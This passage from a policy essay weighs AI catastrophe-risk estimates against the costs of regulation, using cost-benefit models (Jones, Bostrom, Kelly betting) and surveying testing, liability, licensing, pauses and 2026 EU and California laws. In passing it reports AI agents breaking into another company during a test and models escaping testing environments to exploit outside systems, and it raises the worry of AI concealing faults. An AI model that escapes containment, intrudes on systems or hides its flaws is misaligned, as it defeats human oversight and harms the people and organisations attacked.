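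The choice should depend on which decision would be harder to reverse. A testing requirement with an expiry date is much easier to undo than a catastrophe, and the US government relaxed its gene-splicing rules once the experiments had proved mostly safe. The comparison is closer for a long ban. Companies that profit from the ban may resist its repeal, and even if legislators repeal it, they can't restore what people lost while it was in force. An advocate of a ban has to argue that this permanent loss is smaller than the loss the ban might prevent.

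### Who has to justify what

When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. The Wingspread participants put that burden on whoever proposes a risky activity, while the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict one. They argue that government should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns legitimacy as well as accuracy. If officials act on a forecaster's probability, they must be able to explain it to the people they restrict, especially when the restrictions are severe and affect some people more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons why AI risk estimates might be too high, because they think the high estimates, which advocates use to justify restrictions, are the ones that need defending.

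Tokson objects that this principle would strike down existing law, and the fine-particle standards are a good example. The Environmental Protection Agency's experts were all presumably reasonable, yet their estimates of the deaths prevented differed tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor could narrow their principle to exclude only beliefs for which nobody can offer public evidence. Clean-air rules would then survive, but so might an AI rule whose supporters pointed to recorded incidents and described how worse ones could happen, without mentioning a probability.

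Imposing a risk on people also needs justifying. Some philosophers who defend precaution think certain risks are unacceptable because the people exposed to them never consented. A company that releases a powerful AI system acts on its belief that the system is safe enough, and reasonable people reject that belief. It's not clear why they should have to bear the risk when the company doesn't have to accept the restrictions they think are needed.

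One could answer that the state has a stronger duty not to do harm than to prevent it, so it should not restrict people unless it is sure. Defenders of precaution have used the same distinction to support restrictions, because polluting also does harm. Steel replies that passing a regulation is an action too, so government is responsible for the harm its rules do. He is right, but a company also acts when it releases a technology, so the distinction doesn't excuse either the government or the company from giving reasons.

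The Wingspread approach has the opposite fault. Sunstein says a strong principle creates a burden that nobody can meet, and this is clearly true if a company has to prove that its product could never lead to a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell add that the Wingspread statement's main sentence leaves open who should take the precautions and who should pay for them.

A sensible compromise is to require more justification from anyone who would impose a larger burden or a larger risk. A legislator who proposes that companies disclose dangerous test results should have to show that the danger is realistic, and the surveys are part of the evidence for that. If she proposes a ten-year pause, she should also have to show that it would work and that people would not lose more than they gained. A company that wants to release a more capable system could be required to pass specified tests, but not to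 prove that nothing will ever go wrong.

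## Products that are cheap or beneficial

A legislator who wants to stop a technology has to know what people would lose without it. The product analogy makes this easy to forget, because people usually imagine a product that nobody would miss. If people would badly miss the technology, step 4 of the argument (that the technology does not differ from the product in any way that matters) is hard to defend.

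### A novelty drink and a medicine

Suppose a company sells a drink that turns people's tongues blue, and toxicologists give it a 5% chance of killing whoever drinks it. Any government would ban it without a cost-benefit analysis. Now suppose a medicine has the same 5% chance of killing the patient but cures a cancer that kills 60% of the people who have it. Taking the medicine cuts a patient's chance of dying from 60% to 5%. If a regulator banned it for the same reason as the drink, 55 more of every hundred patients would die.

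The same goes for catastrophes, although the benefit has to be enormous. If the drink had a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 400 million lives, and the only benefit would be that it turns some people's tongues blue. A medicine with that risk would also not be worth approving if it cured a disease that kills a million people a year, since it would take 400 years to save that many lives. But if it were the only way to stop a plague that was about to kill a billion people, refusing it would lead to more expected deaths than approving it.

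The verdict on the drink doesn't apply to the medicine, even though the stated probability is the same. The drink was an easy case because people would lose almost nothing if it were banned. Unlike the medicine, it also meets Gardiner's condition for using maximin, which is that people care little about the gains they give up.

### Approving too soon and approving too late

Drug regulators have to weigh benefits against dangers, and they can err in either direction. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Doctors in other countries gave it to pregnant women, and it caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies. Since Congress tightened the law in 1962, companies have had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective.

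Waiting for proof can also kill people. In 1986 researchers gave the drug AZT to about half of 282 patients with AIDS or a related condition, and a placebo to the rest. They stopped the trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. The FDA approved the drug a few months later, and in 1988 activists protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to other treatments. But a later trial found that people with HIV but no symptoms did not live longer if they started AZT early, so it was still unclear who should take the drug when the FDA approved it.

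Regulators are probably tempted to wait too long before approving a drug. If they approve a dangerous one, they can expect to see its victims on television. But when people die of a disease because approval was slow, their families may never learn that a drug could have saved them.

How long a drug should be tested depends partly on how many lives it would save. Suppose a heart drug would save 5,000 people a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 20,000 people before doctors noticed. If another year of trials had an even chance of finding the defect, it would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, but 5,000 people would die during the delay whom the drug would have saved. The extra year would be worthwhile for a drug with the same risk that would save only 500 people a year.

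Companies can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers, and the FDA can withdraw it later. A regulator of a possibly catastrophic technology would lack both advantages, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to withdraw the technology. That is a good reason to tolerate longer delays than the FDA would, but the delays still have a downside.

### What "cheap" can mean

Defending a strict rule because the product is "cheap" is ambiguous, since the word can mean that people would lose little by giving it up, that it sells for a low price, or that it costs little to make.

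A product is easy to give up, and the case for regulating it is easy to make, if something else does the job nearly as well. Refrigerators used to contain chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict these chemicals, manufacturers found replacements, and few people noticed the change. Some of AI's benefits may have good substitutes too. If a program that only reads medical scans could find tumours as well as a far more general system, patients would lose less than it seems from a rule that stopped the general system but allowed the scan reader.

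A cheap product may be worth a great deal to its users. Economists call the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they actually pay *consumer surplus*. Suppose a million people each buy a water filter for $2, and the most they would have paid ranges evenly from $2 to $12. They spend $2 million, but the filters are worth $7 million to them, so their surplus is $5 million. If each filter costs $1.50 to make, the company also earns $500,000. A regulator who judged the cost of a ban by the company's sales would put it at $2 million, but buyers and the company would together lose $5.5 million.

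AI chatbots may have a large consumer surplus, since many people use them free or for about $20 a month. The Forecasting Research Institute forecasts that American users would want about $450 to give up AI for a month. That figure also suggests a large surplus, but it probably overstates it, because people tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

A product that is cheap to make or copy is hard to control, so a rule may remove the benefit without reducing the risk. Some companies publish their AI models' *weights*, the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. Suppose a government bans a published model and 90% of its users obey. If the danger comes entirely from the 10% who don't, the country loses 90% of the benefit and the risk stays the same. If every copy is equally dangerous, the ban also removes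 about 90% of the risk. Such a ban therefore works better against accidents in ordinary use than against deliberate misuse by people who would ignore it.

Published AI models are in one respect harder to control than nuclear weapons, because copying a file requires no material that inspectors can look for, such as the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. But training one of the most advanced models takes a huge data centre and a great deal of money, so a rule that applied before publication would need to cover only a few companies.

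### How many lives a delay costs

The cost-benefit inequality expresses forgone benefits in money, but for a technology that might save lives, we can compare deaths directly. The arithmetic below is our own and starts from an assumption that strongly favours the technology.

A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. About 60 million people die each year. If a technology would end all those deaths, and delaying it would remove the whole 5% risk, the number of people who died during the delay would match the expected number saved after a little under seven years (400/60). If the delay removed only one percentage point of risk, it would save 80 million lives on average, and that many people would die in 16 months. For such a technology, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, because 60 million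 is 0.75% of 8 billion.

The break-even delay is ten times as long if the technology would end only a tenth of deaths.

| Risk removed by the delay | Technology would end all deaths | Technology would end a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 6.7 years | 67 years |
| 1 percentage point | 16 months | 13 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 7 weeks | 16 months |

Even a tenth may be optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. If those were the only lives that faster progress saved, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth a delay of about 70 years. AI would presumably help with other diseases too, but the benefits are as uncertain as the danger, so advocates of speed shouldn't treat them as guaranteed.

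Medicine also usually postpones deaths instead of preventing them. Suppose that curing whatever kills a typical patient would give her ten more years, and that a typical victim of the catastrophe would lose 40. Counted in years of life, removing the 5% risk is then worth a delay of about 27 years, and removing one percentage point of risk about five. The original figures apply only if the technology would stop ageing, because everyone who died would then lose the same very long life.

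Counting future generations also lengthens the acceptable delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would mostly leave them unaffected. Including one more generation of 8 billion people doubles every figure in the table. But a delay may leave humanity exposed to other dangers that the technology could have reduced. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs AI against such dangers and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative.

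Adding up lives also leaves out consent. The people a catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk, although people waiting for a cure haven't agreed to a delay either. Anyone who thinks killing someone is worse than failing to save someone will accept a delay that leads to somewhat more deaths than it prevents.

Most of these corrections favour waiting longer, but none supports a delay that does not reduce the risk. If the technology would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a ten-year pause that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives but allow 60 million deaths that the technology would have prevented.

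### Jones's model of growth and extinction

A technology may make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He argues that an AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

In his simpler model, society runs a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year brings a probability δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society chooses *T* to maximise

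e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

Here *N* is the population, *u(c)* is the well-being that a person gets each year from consuming *c*, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. *N* and ρ scale the total up or down without affecting the best choice of *T*. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

*u′(c)* is the value of a little extra consumption, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v(c)* at about 6 for the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss in the first year of AI is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should switch it on. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and society should never switch it on.

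As people get richer, they value staying alive more and extra consumption less, so *v(c)* rises. Society should switch the AI off when *v(c)* reaches g/δ, which is 10 in the first example. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1, so well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7.

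| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". His model is still useful because it shows how much the acceptable risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer and has nothing to do with AI. Two officials who agree on every fact about the technology could accept very different risks because one of them thinks great wealth adds little to a good life. Poor people might reasonably accept more risk than rich people because they have more to gain from extra consumption.

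The surveyed 5% fits better into his second model, in which introducing AI carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where *U* is the total well-being of everyone over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10%, one that brings unlimited consumption at once, and one that raises growth to 10% and also doubles life expectancy.

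| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption can raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so it would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, and accounting for this halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1%. The benefit of longer lives is not capped in this way. In Jones's words, longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both affect how long people can expect to live.

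With γ at 2, the median researcher's 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is just above the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, and far below it if AI also doubles their lifespans. People who accept the 5% estimate may therefore still disagree about whether to stop, because they disagree about whether AI will cure diseases or only improve consumer products.

However, doubling everyone's lifespan is a big assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected Americans in 2100 to live only about 12% longer with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Putting that and the panel's forecast of 5% growth into Jones's equation, with γ at 2, gives an acceptable risk of about 8%. That is still above the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but below the 10% from the survey a year later.

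In Jones's model, a society that cares more about the future accepts less risk only if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If it does, many future people would benefit too, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. That figure is hard to believe, and it depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones admits that many people see a difference and would want to be more careful. His model also compares using AI with never using it, although he mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen.

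### Bostrom on the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom once showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people now alive and mostly favours much shorter delays. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. This is a good answer to the aeroplane question, because a patient who refuses surgery may die anyway, unlike a passenger who stays safely at home.

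Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average lifespan when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These are statements about average lifespan, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that a 97% risk would be acceptable all things considered.

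He then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In his simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch at once. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is about seven months. For a risk that starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 2.6 years if it halves.

Some of these waits seem too short even by Bostrom's own figures. He gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. With the lower death rate, the best wait in the same model is about 2.3 years instead of seven months when a 5% risk halves each year, and roughly ten years instead of eight months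 when a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after someone builds a superintelligent system, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours building it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He also considers safety tests whose results decide when to launch. In one of his eight scenarios, testing delays the launch by about a year and a half on average and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. That supports a testing rule over a ban or no rule, but only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, as Bostrom says.

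The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's whole exercise reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and treats people as if they cared mainly about their own well-being. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

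The objection about preferences seems strong. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, whereas Bostrom's simplest model implies that a risk of up to 33% is worth taking for the 20 years alone. Respondents may not have thought much about their answers, but a government can't claim to serve people's interests while ignoring what many of them say they want.

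A majority vote would also leave some disagreements unresolved. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait, while young and healthy people can wait longer. A healthy majority might vote for a delay that many of the sick would not survive. But if the minority insisted on an early launch, the majority could fairly object that this would put everyone's lives at risk.

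Bostrom also does little to estimate how likely medicine is to lengthen lives without superintelligence. He accepts that a medical breakthrough could make it worth waiting much longer for superintelligence, and that more specialised AI might produce one. If so, superintelligence has a partial substitute, and people would lose less by giving it up than his main tables suggest.

### Good bets that stake everything

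The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he might accept a 2% risk from AI, compares opponents of AI to the campaigners against nuclear power. He argues that those campaigners made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, which caused the world to burn more fossil fuel. The blogger Scott Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power, but replies that people should not stake everything on even a very good bet.

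Alexander relies on the *Kelly criterion*, a betting rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956. Suppose you have $1,000, and each day you can bet as much as you like, double or nothing, on a coin flip you have a 75% chance of calling correctly. If you bet everything each day, you will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but a 76% chance of having nothing. Kelly's rule here is to bet half your money each day. This makes the average logarithm of your wealth grow as fast as possible, and in the long run you will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always bets a different share.

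Alexander compares developing science and technology to making a series of bets. Society has lost some, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide, but it recovered and won many others. He thinks a technology that might kill everyone is different because society could not recover from losing that bet.

Kelly's mathematics supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule forbids any bet that could lose everything, whether the chance of losing is 5% or one in a trillion. Alexander doesn't want to forbid every such bet, because he accepts that every technology has some minuscule chance of destroying the world and would find it depressing if nobody ever built AI. He therefore needs another way to decide which risks are small enough to take. Jones's model also uses a logarithm when γ is 1, but it allows a one-in-three chance of extinction because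 the value of death is set at zero instead of minus infinity.

Kelly's rule also assumes that the money you don't bet is safe, but war or disease could still destroy humanity if it gave up AI. The rule is designed for a long series of bets of adjustable size, which makes it a poor guide to a single bet that can't be made smaller. Developers could perhaps divide the bet by building slightly more capable systems one at a time and stopping if one went badly. But that works only if early failures are small and visible, and Alexander worries about an AI that hides its faults until it can do the most damage.

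His argument is stronger when he considers many gambles together. If humanity took ten gambles like AI, each with an even chance of killing everyone, it would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all. If each gamble instead had the surveyed 5% chance of killing everyone, ten independent gambles would carry a 40% chance of extinction. A government that judged each technology separately might find every one worth the risk, so it also needs a limit on the total risk it will accept.

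## From a risk estimate to a particular rule

After a government decides how much risk to accept, it still has to choose a law, and a probability of catastrophe is little help with that. The aeroplane question leaves out this problem because a passenger can remove her whole risk by staying at the gate, so she only has to decide whether 10% is too much. A legislator who gives AI the same 10% might pass a law that halves the risk, leaves it unchanged, or increases it. To use the cost-benefit inequality, she needs *r*, the share of the risk that her law would remove, as well as *p*, which the surveys supply.

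### Five per cent compared with what?

Suppose three researchers all expect Congress to pass a testing law, and each writes 5% on a questionnaire. One thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the law. Another thinks it would be 5% either way. The third thinks it would be 3% without the law, because the law will drive developers to countries with no safety rules. Their median and mean are both 5%, but the law lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by two points, depending on who is right. AI Impacts' questions don't specify what respondents should assume about regulation, so its results could contain any mixture of these views.

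Astronomers' risk estimates have a clear baseline. When they gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, they meant 3% if nobody deflected it. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why that figure is useful. If space agencies were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but the agencies would still need to do the deflecting. The reader thinks climate scientists also have a reasonably clear baseline, because a company with no incentive to cut its emissions will ignore them. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI and no danger, and companies already do some safety work just to sell their products.

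The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI policy seems too strong. A legislator needs to know the chance of catastrophe if her bill passes and the chance if it fails, allowing for how companies would act in each case. She doesn't need to know how dangerous AI would be if nobody did any safety work. An expert could estimate both chances, although the difference between two guesses is even less reliable than either of them. In the study of 272 experts, participants estimated how severe each risk would be with and without cost-effective efforts to reduce it. That is fairly close to what she needs, but the questions did not cover any particular law.

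### What slower progress might achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel comes closest to estimating the effect of slowing AI. Its median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

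The panel's answers also bear on the worry that slowing AI would leave people exposed to other dangers. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to roughly 30%, which would make the total about 7%. Medians don't combine exactly, but on these figures the risk from everything else is about 5% in both scenarios, so the panel apparently doesn't expect rapid AI to protect people much from dangers such as wars and plagues.

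A law slowing AI would not necessarily reduce the risk by eight percentage points. People who take fewer medicines are healthier on average, but throwing away a patient's tablets would not make her healthier. Progress might be slow because advanced AI turns out to be extremely hard to build, which would itself make the world safer. If advanced AI is easy to build and a government holds companies back, anyone who evades the law can still build it. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, but they don't specify who slowed it down, how, or whether other countries joined in.

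Even so, a law might be worthwhile if it achieved only a small part of the difference. To justify its $2.9 trillion cost to the United States, the ten-year pause considered earlier would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of Americans by about 0.6 percentage points. That is only a thirteenth of the eight-point gap if progress would otherwise be rapid. If progress would be slow anyway, the risk is only 2%, and the pause would have to remove nearly a third of it.

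### Reporting, testing and liability

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a rough way to judge how much justification a rule needs. They want stronger reasons for a rule that acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process. A licence for AI developers meant to stop other people from misusing their models has at least the first two features.

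*Disclosure and incident reporting* have few of these features and cost the least. Reports can tell other companies what went wrong and show governments where they need stricter rules, but only if companies notice the incidents and the law covers them. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says California's law requires companies to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Campaigners want the law to cover more incidents like the AI hackings of summer 2026. Public reports could also teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, so companies should probably send some details to the government in confidence.

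A reporting rule that cost $100 million would be worth the expense if it had a one-in-48-million chance of saving the whole US population. Nobody could estimate so small an effect, but reports of ordinary accidents and break-ins are useful enough to justify the rule without counting any chance of extinction.

*Independent testing* can find a dangerous ability before a company releases a system to the public. It costs more, and it depends on testers who know what to look for and can say what they find. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, complained of limited access in a 2024 evaluation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure"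 to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back. State officials could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors themselves, as California's expert advisers recommended in November 2026.

A test can also do harm by reassuring people. Suppose five of every hundred new systems are dangerous and a test catches three of them. If companies then give the systems that passed so much more freedom that a dangerous one is three times as likely to cause a disaster, the two it missed pose as much risk as six would have without the test, a fifth more than the original five. Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited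 weaknesses in outside systems. A law that requires more tests should also require better containment.

To justify requiring tests, a legislator needs some reason to think that the danger is realistic and that a test could detect it. The surveys are weak evidence that the danger is realistic, and they provide no evidence that a test could detect it.

*Liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. The legislator can let the company estimate the probabilities, since it knows its own systems better than she does. But the incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion can pay at most about one five-thousandth of the official value of all American lives, which is about $4,800 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's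 *AI as Normal Technology* that it may also be hard to prove what caused the harm, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the risk in advance, and insurers would want to inspect what they were covering. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since 1957, but Congress also capped their liability because no insurer could have covered the worst possible accident. Like the survey respondents, an insurer covering an AI catastrophe would have to estimate the risk without past cases. Liability and insurance therefore suit limited harms such as break-ins. They reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent small harms also prevent large ones.

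### Licences, pauses and bans

Under a *licensing* system, a company needs the government's permission to build or release an advanced model, so a regulator can stop a dangerous model before it does damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing is brittle. Criminals will ignore it, and as training gets cheaper, a government will have to watch more people to enforce it. If licences leave only a few companies in the market, a flaw in one company's model will affect everyone who relies on it, and fewer researchers will have the access needed to find the flaw. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports a more cynical view, that leading companies advertise the danger to get regulation that keeps out competitors.

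They also cite the American government's attempt to control encryption by restricting exports of encryption software. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison works better for small AI models than for the most advanced ones, which few organisations can afford to train. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that others match the leading models within months. That makes a licence much less useful as a permanent barrier, but a few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair vulnerable software. An advocate of licensing therefore has to estimate how much of the danger comes from the most advanced systems and how quickly unlicensed developers would catch up, neither of which can be read off a stated probability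 of catastrophe.

A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up with the systems they study, but it could also give the lead to someone less careful. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the United States must not slow down its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Whether the lead changes hands depends on who joins the pause. Suppose a careful company and a careless rival are racing to build a powerful system, and the winner's system determines whether there is a catastrophe.

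| | Chance that the careful company wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Only the careful company pauses | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Both pause | 80% | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |

The pause halves the risk from any company that pauses, but if only the careful company does, the overall risk rises. All these numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on a 5% risk and still disagree about a pause because they disagree about what the rival will do. A legislator who wants to pause AI in one country should therefore worry less about whether researchers say 5% or 10% and more about whether other countries will pause too.

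A *ban* could remove almost all of the risk if every country enforced it, but it would also remove the most benefit. Suppose a permanent ban cost the United States a tenth of its output for 50 years. At today's output, and without discounting, that is about $144 trillion, and the ban would have to lower every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by three percentage points to break even. The choice of survey matters here, because three points is 60% of the researchers' 5% estimate but more than the superforecasters' entire 0.38%, so someone who accepts the lower estimate should reject even a ban that worked perfectly. The true break-even reduction is probably larger, because the official value of a life is too high for such large changes in risk, though counting future generations would make it smaller.

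Legislators also have to define what they are banning. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. The ban might cover existing products if a system had to meet only some of these criteria, because AI systems in 2026 had already broken into other organisations' computers.

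### Rules that work at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the dispute about *p*. They want governments to adopt policies that help on balance even if the danger is negligible, and to prefer policies that at least do no harm if their own view of AI is wrong. The best candidates, which they call "no regret" policies, include transparency, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and more research on risks. They also want stronger defences against attacks that AI might assist, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

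A reader objected that policies should also help if the risk is high. Most of the "no regret" policies would help, since a government facing a 10% chance of catastrophe would still want incident reports. But they might be far from enough at that level of risk.

The table below classifies policies by whether they would greatly reduce a risk of around 10%, which is the test in the stricter version of the objection. The placings are judgements, and some are debatable.

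| | Would greatly reduce a high risk | Would do little about a high risk, or raise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth having if the risk is negligible** | Independent testing, if tests can detect the danger and a regulator can act on the results | Disclosure and incident reporting; liability and insurance; encouraging companies to publish their models |
| **Not worth having if the risk is negligible** | A pause or ban that all the leading countries enforce; licensing that is hard to evade | A pause or ban in one country; licensing that is easy to evade |

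Independent testing is the only instrument that might pass both tests, and only under two conditions. It is worth having even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible, because it can also catch ordinary faults. The published models are an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They favour wide access because it spreads defences and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they admit that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, which is difficult here because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

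A government can also adopt a light rule now and prepare a stricter one for later. Several American proposals would let officials shut down a particular model in an emergency. California's advisers would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the company could challenge it in court. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with stricter conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or badly hurt more than 50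 people or cause over $1 billion in losses. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape.

Emergency powers impose little burden until officials use them, and to use them officials would need evidence about a specific model. A judge would not halt a model just because the median researcher gives AI in general a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The powers would fail, though, if the danger came without warning or if copies of the model were running on computers the company didn't control.

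### What governments had done by December 2026

The European Union has some of the broadest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. If the Commission is not satisfied with the answers, it can evaluate models itself, impose fines and remove models from the market. Campaigners and researchers have urged it to be ready to use all these powers. They also complain that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. The Act's preamble mentions major accidents, weapons and loss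 of control among the risks, but gives no probability for any of them.

California began with a much weaker law than its legislature had wanted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Tokson supports, and appointed experts to suggest an alternative. In June 2025 they reported growing evidence that AI models could contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and warned of "irreversible harm". Newsom then signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) quotes Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, as wanting "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk".

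SB 53 was meant in large part to improve understanding, by making companies produce evidence that officials can check. This is supposed to ease what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and other policy researchers, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may fix bad rules in place and those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

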